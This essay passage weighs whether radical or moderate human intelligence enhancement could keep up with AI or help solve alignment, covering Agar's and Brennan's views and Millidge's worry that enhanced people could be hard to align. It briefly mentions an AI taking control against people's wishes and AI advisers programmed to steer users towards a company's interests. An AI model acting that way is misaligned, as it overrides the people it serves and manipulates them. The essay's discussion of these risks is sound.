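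If the yearly chance of AGI is 5 percent, the chance that it won't have arrived is 36 percent after 20 years, 17 percent after 35 and 8 percent after 50. At 10 percent a year, the figures are 12, 2.5 and 0.5 percent. Anyone who rejects moderate selection purely because it is slow therefore has a stronger reason to reject radical selection, which would take longer. Advocates can reply that radical selection would do far more good if it did arrive in time, but they need to support that claim about the size of the benefit with something other than timing.

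### Whether any brain could keep pace with software

Chess gives a rough idea of how long the children might keep up if they did arrive in time. Suppose a champion whose intelligence is 3 standard deviations above average had instead been born 7 above. One estimate, which Grace thought unjustified, is that 2 standard deviations are worth 300 Elo points. On that estimate, the champion would gain 600 points, and their expected score against a program that had been 768 points ahead would rise from about 1 percent to 28 percent.

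That would be a real contest, and no moderate enhancement would come close to producing one. But if chess programs improved by 45 points a year, they would gain 600 points in just over 13 years, while the champion was still at school.

A brain also has to fit inside a skull, run on the energy from food and send signals through living cells. A commenter on *Superbabies* thinks these limits put a ceiling on human intelligence, so that a person with an IQ of 300 might be no cleverer than one with an IQ of 250. Another expects bigger brains to keep raising intelligence well beyond the present range. Even if the second commenter is right, nobody can double the size of a living scientist's brain, while developers can give software more computing power whenever they can afford it.

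Copying makes the difference larger still. Millidge estimates that if enhanced children cost about $100,000 each, a trillion dollars, roughly what companies spend on data centres, would pay for ten million a year. Each child would need their own upbringing and education, but a developer can train an AI model once and then run as many copies as there are chips for.

Radical enhancement would probably fail at matching AI, just as moderate enhancement does. It could still enable researchers to solve alignment, which doesn't require them to keep pace with AI. But radical enhancement is the only kind that works only if alignment is too hard for moderately enhanced people and not too hard for radically enhanced ones. Nobody has evidence that its difficulty falls in that range. If alignment takes more than 7 standard deviations to solve, or can't be solved by thinking alone, radical enhancement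 fails too.

### Agar's case against radical enhancement

Nicholas Agar thinks people would have good reason to refuse radical enhancement even if it worked. *Review of "Truly Human Enhancement"* (McBain, 2014) explains that he separates two kinds of benefit. External goods are results, such as a chess player's prize money or a cure for a disease. Internal goods come from the activity itself, such as the experience of slowly learning to read the board. On his view, external goods keep increasing with ability, but internal goods increase up to a point and then decline, because people value an achievement partly by imagining themselves doing it. Someone who has kicked a ball can imagine a little of what Lionel Messi experiences, but not what a robotically enhanced Messi would experience.

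Agar's other worry is that radically enhanced people would no longer care about what they cared about before. Their old memories might seem trivial to them and their old friends dull. They would probably be pleased with the change, but Agar doesn't find this reassuring. The people taken over by aliens in the film *Invasion of the Body Snatchers* are also perfectly content, and they want everyone else to join them.

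Radical enhancement also poses a risk to everyone else. People think it right to save a person from a burning building before a cat, because they give persons a higher moral status. Agar fears that if radically enhanced people had a higher status still, they would be rescued before ordinary people and might be entitled to sacrifice them for important goals.

Much of this is guesswork, as the review of *Truly Human Enhancement* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews complains. If our descendants found today's hardest problems boring, they could look for harder ones. They might also conclude that Peter Singer is right about animals, and treat less intelligent beings better than we do. In *Enhancement and the Conservative Bias*, Davies doubts that enhancement would pull couples apart as Agar predicts. Two people who love Bach might move on to music too complex for us to imagine, but they would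 probably still share a love of music.

### Whether the threat from AI outweighs Agar's objections

Agar accepts that radical enhancement could bring enormous external goods, including cures for cancer and heart disease. In McBain's account, he answers that people may sometimes accept such goods without having to pursue them by radically enhancing themselves. This answer works well for medicine, because a cure for cancer is just as good if an ordinary scientist or an AI system finds it.

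It works less well for defence against AI. If ordinary researchers can't solve alignment and nobody can trust AI to solve it, radically enhanced people might be the only ones who could provide that defence. Agar's reasons for caring about human life as it is would then support enhancing some people, because extinction would end everything he wants to protect. Davies cites a similar point from Pugh and colleagues, that some changes may be necessary to preserve what people already value.

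A serious threat of extinction would therefore outweigh Agar's objections if radical enhancement were likely to prevent it. But the enhanced people would suffer the harms whether or not it worked, and the benefit depends on whether they arrive in time, whether they find a solution, and whether a less harmful response would have been good enough.

The most likely methods also avoid some of Agar's objections, because an embryo has no friends, memories or values to lose. His worry about people who aren't enhanced remains, including his prediction that ordinary scientists would feel cut off from discoveries they couldn't understand. AI could cause that part of the loss without any enhancement. The computer-checked proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which no mathematician can explain yet, is an early example.

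### Reaching radical enhancement by moderate steps

Brennan (2023) argues in *Weak transhumanism* that we need not choose between moderate and radical enhancement. He accepts most of Agar's worries but thinks they apply only to sudden change. Suppose one generation enhances itself moderately and keeps its values and relationships. Its new level becomes normal, and the next generation takes another moderate step. After enough steps, people would be radically enhanced by our standards, but nobody would have gone through a radical change.

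Brennan adds three conditions. Each new enhancement has to be moderate compared with the person's own baseline, that baseline has to be measured at age two or later, and some enhancements have to happen before birth or in early childhood. The last two conditions address the problem that a child in the tenth generation would need all ten steps at once to keep up with its parents, which would be a radical change for an adult. But a baby has only a basic sense of self, and people rarely remember anything from before they were three.

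Society would also have to stop if the only available step were radical. Brennan would make an exception for someone who had refused earlier enhancements and later wanted to catch up, but not for a whole population taking a radical step.

People may already have taken something like his first few steps without genetic technology. *SRG 4*, notes for a reading group on Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, reports that people gained about 3 IQ points per decade for much of the twentieth century. That is 7 or 8 points per 25-year generation, about the same gain as choosing the best of ten embryos. Researchers disagree about how much of the rise was in intelligence itself, but grandparents and grandchildren could still understand each other.

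The plan is far too slow to serve as a response to AI. At 7 points per generation, reaching 7 standard deviations would take 15 generations, or about 375 years. Even at 15 points per generation, it would take 175 years. Brennan proposes the plan to avoid the losses that Agar describes, not as a defence against AI.

He does show that "radical or none" is a false choice over the long run, because moderate steps can add up. They may also make a later radical step safer. Iterated selection would use the same kind of polygenic scores as ordinary selection, and the children parents are choosing now will give the first direct evidence of whether those scores work and what side effects they have. A society that refused every moderate step would have to take the radical one with much less information.

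### Whether radically enhanced people would be safe

The plan to have radically enhanced people solve alignment assumes they would be on humanity's side. In 2025 Millidge argued that ensuring this may be harder than aligning AI. If society relied on millions of people far more intelligent than everyone else, it would gradually hand them control of science, the economy and government. Their goals would then matter as much as a superintelligence's, and humans have a poor record. Clever people have plotted coups and betrayed their friends, and power tends to make people worse.

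Developers also have far more control over an AI model than anyone has over a child. They choose its training data, know the algorithm that trained it, and can often read its reasoning. They can test it in simulations, go back to an earlier version if it behaves badly, and copy it once it behaves well. None of this is possible with a person. Geneticists don't know which variants would make someone reliably kind, and an experiment to find out would take 20 years. If a tenth of the enhanced children grew up to be highly intelligent sociopaths, nobody could switch them off. Millidge concludes that people who can't align AI with all these advantages have no hope of aligning enhanced humans.

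Yudkowsky and Soares give the usual answer, that people come "pre-aligned". Millidge replies that the moral values we most want to pass on come mainly from culture and language, which AI models also learn from. He seems right that AI can learn what people value. But learning what is right may not motivate a model to do it, while people who grow up in families at least start with ordinary human feelings for others. Those feelings don't guarantee that people will be good, as Millidge's examples show.

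Benson-Tilsen gives a better reply in his comments on *Methods for strong human germline engineering*, though he was answering other critics. Two unrelated people differ at 5 or 10 million places in their DNA, and he expects the methods he favours to make a difference comparable to thousands of variants. Most of the differences among these children would still come from genes nobody chose and from their lives. They would vary in temperament and in what they wanted, as other children do.

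Human variety can be a safeguard, because decent people can notice dangerous ones and resist them. Millidge thinks it makes the problem harder, because society would have to align each person separately, whereas developers can align one model and copy it. But any mistake in that model would also be in every copy.

The reply gets weaker as the enhancement gets more extreme. Benson-Tilsen hopes for many people from a distribution whose average is 6 standard deviations above today's, but he warns that deliberately aiming for 9 could be quite dangerous. One commenter expects an arms race in which governments breed children for intelligence and political loyalty, which would destroy the variety the reply depends on. Benson-Tilsen wants parents to decide and governments not to be involved.

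It isn't clear which problem is harder overall, but Millidge's argument does show that radical enhancement differs in kind from moderate enhancement. Raising a child's IQ by 7 points creates no new alignment problem, while raising it by 100 points creates a serious worry. The gains most likely to solve alignment are therefore also the most likely to create a new alignment problem.

### Responses that don't require enhancing anyone

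The second claim behind the all-or-nothing choice, that nothing else could help, is much easier to refute.

Governments could limit AI development, as Yudkowsky and Soares want. This would slow the growth of the gap between people and AI without requiring anyone to be more intelligent, though it's uncertain whether countries would agree to limits and obey them. Moderate embryo selection becomes more useful if the limits last long enough for the children to grow up, while training helps even during a short pause.

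People can also use AI as a tool while still making the decisions themselves, which Erler and Müller call intellectual augmentation. A calculator gives its owner the right answer without improving their arithmetic. AI systems already help doctors diagnose patients. Some philosophers have proposed AI moral advisers that would either recommend actions based on the user's own values or ask Socratic questions to make the user think harder.

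METR's pilot study suggests that a better AI model can speed people up far more than any drug has. Such tools can stay useful even when AI is superhuman at the task, if someone can tell when to trust them. Erler and Müller warn that a company could program an AI adviser to push users towards choices that benefit the company. The fact-checkers in Google DeepMind's study tended to follow the AI even when it was wrong. Training people to judge AI advice would make the tools safer and more useful, and it is a moderate enhancement in the broad sense that includes education.

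In some activities, people can accept that AI is better. Chess players have known for about twenty years that they can't beat the best programs, and they still study openings, enter tournaments and admire Magnus Carlsen. Agar's idea of internal goods explains why, since the pleasure of learning to play well never depended on being the best player. Acceptance wouldn't protect people from an AI system that might take control against their wishes, but most human activities aren't contests with such a system. A club player who gained 50 Elo points would win more games against their friends and enjoy understanding the game better.

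These responses can be combined with each other and with moderate enhancement. A government could restrict the most dangerous AI research, pay for better training for the people who oversee the rest, and let parents screen embryos for disease, without believing that any of these would be enough alone.

Moderate enhancement also has benefits unrelated to AI. A child with a lower inherited risk of heart disease is better off no matter how well machines can reason. A year of education can help someone understand a contract or a medical diagnosis, and a doctor who stays alert on a night shift makes fewer mistakes. Benefits at work could shrink if AI takes over the job, but until then they depend on what the person can do, not on how far ahead the best AI system is.
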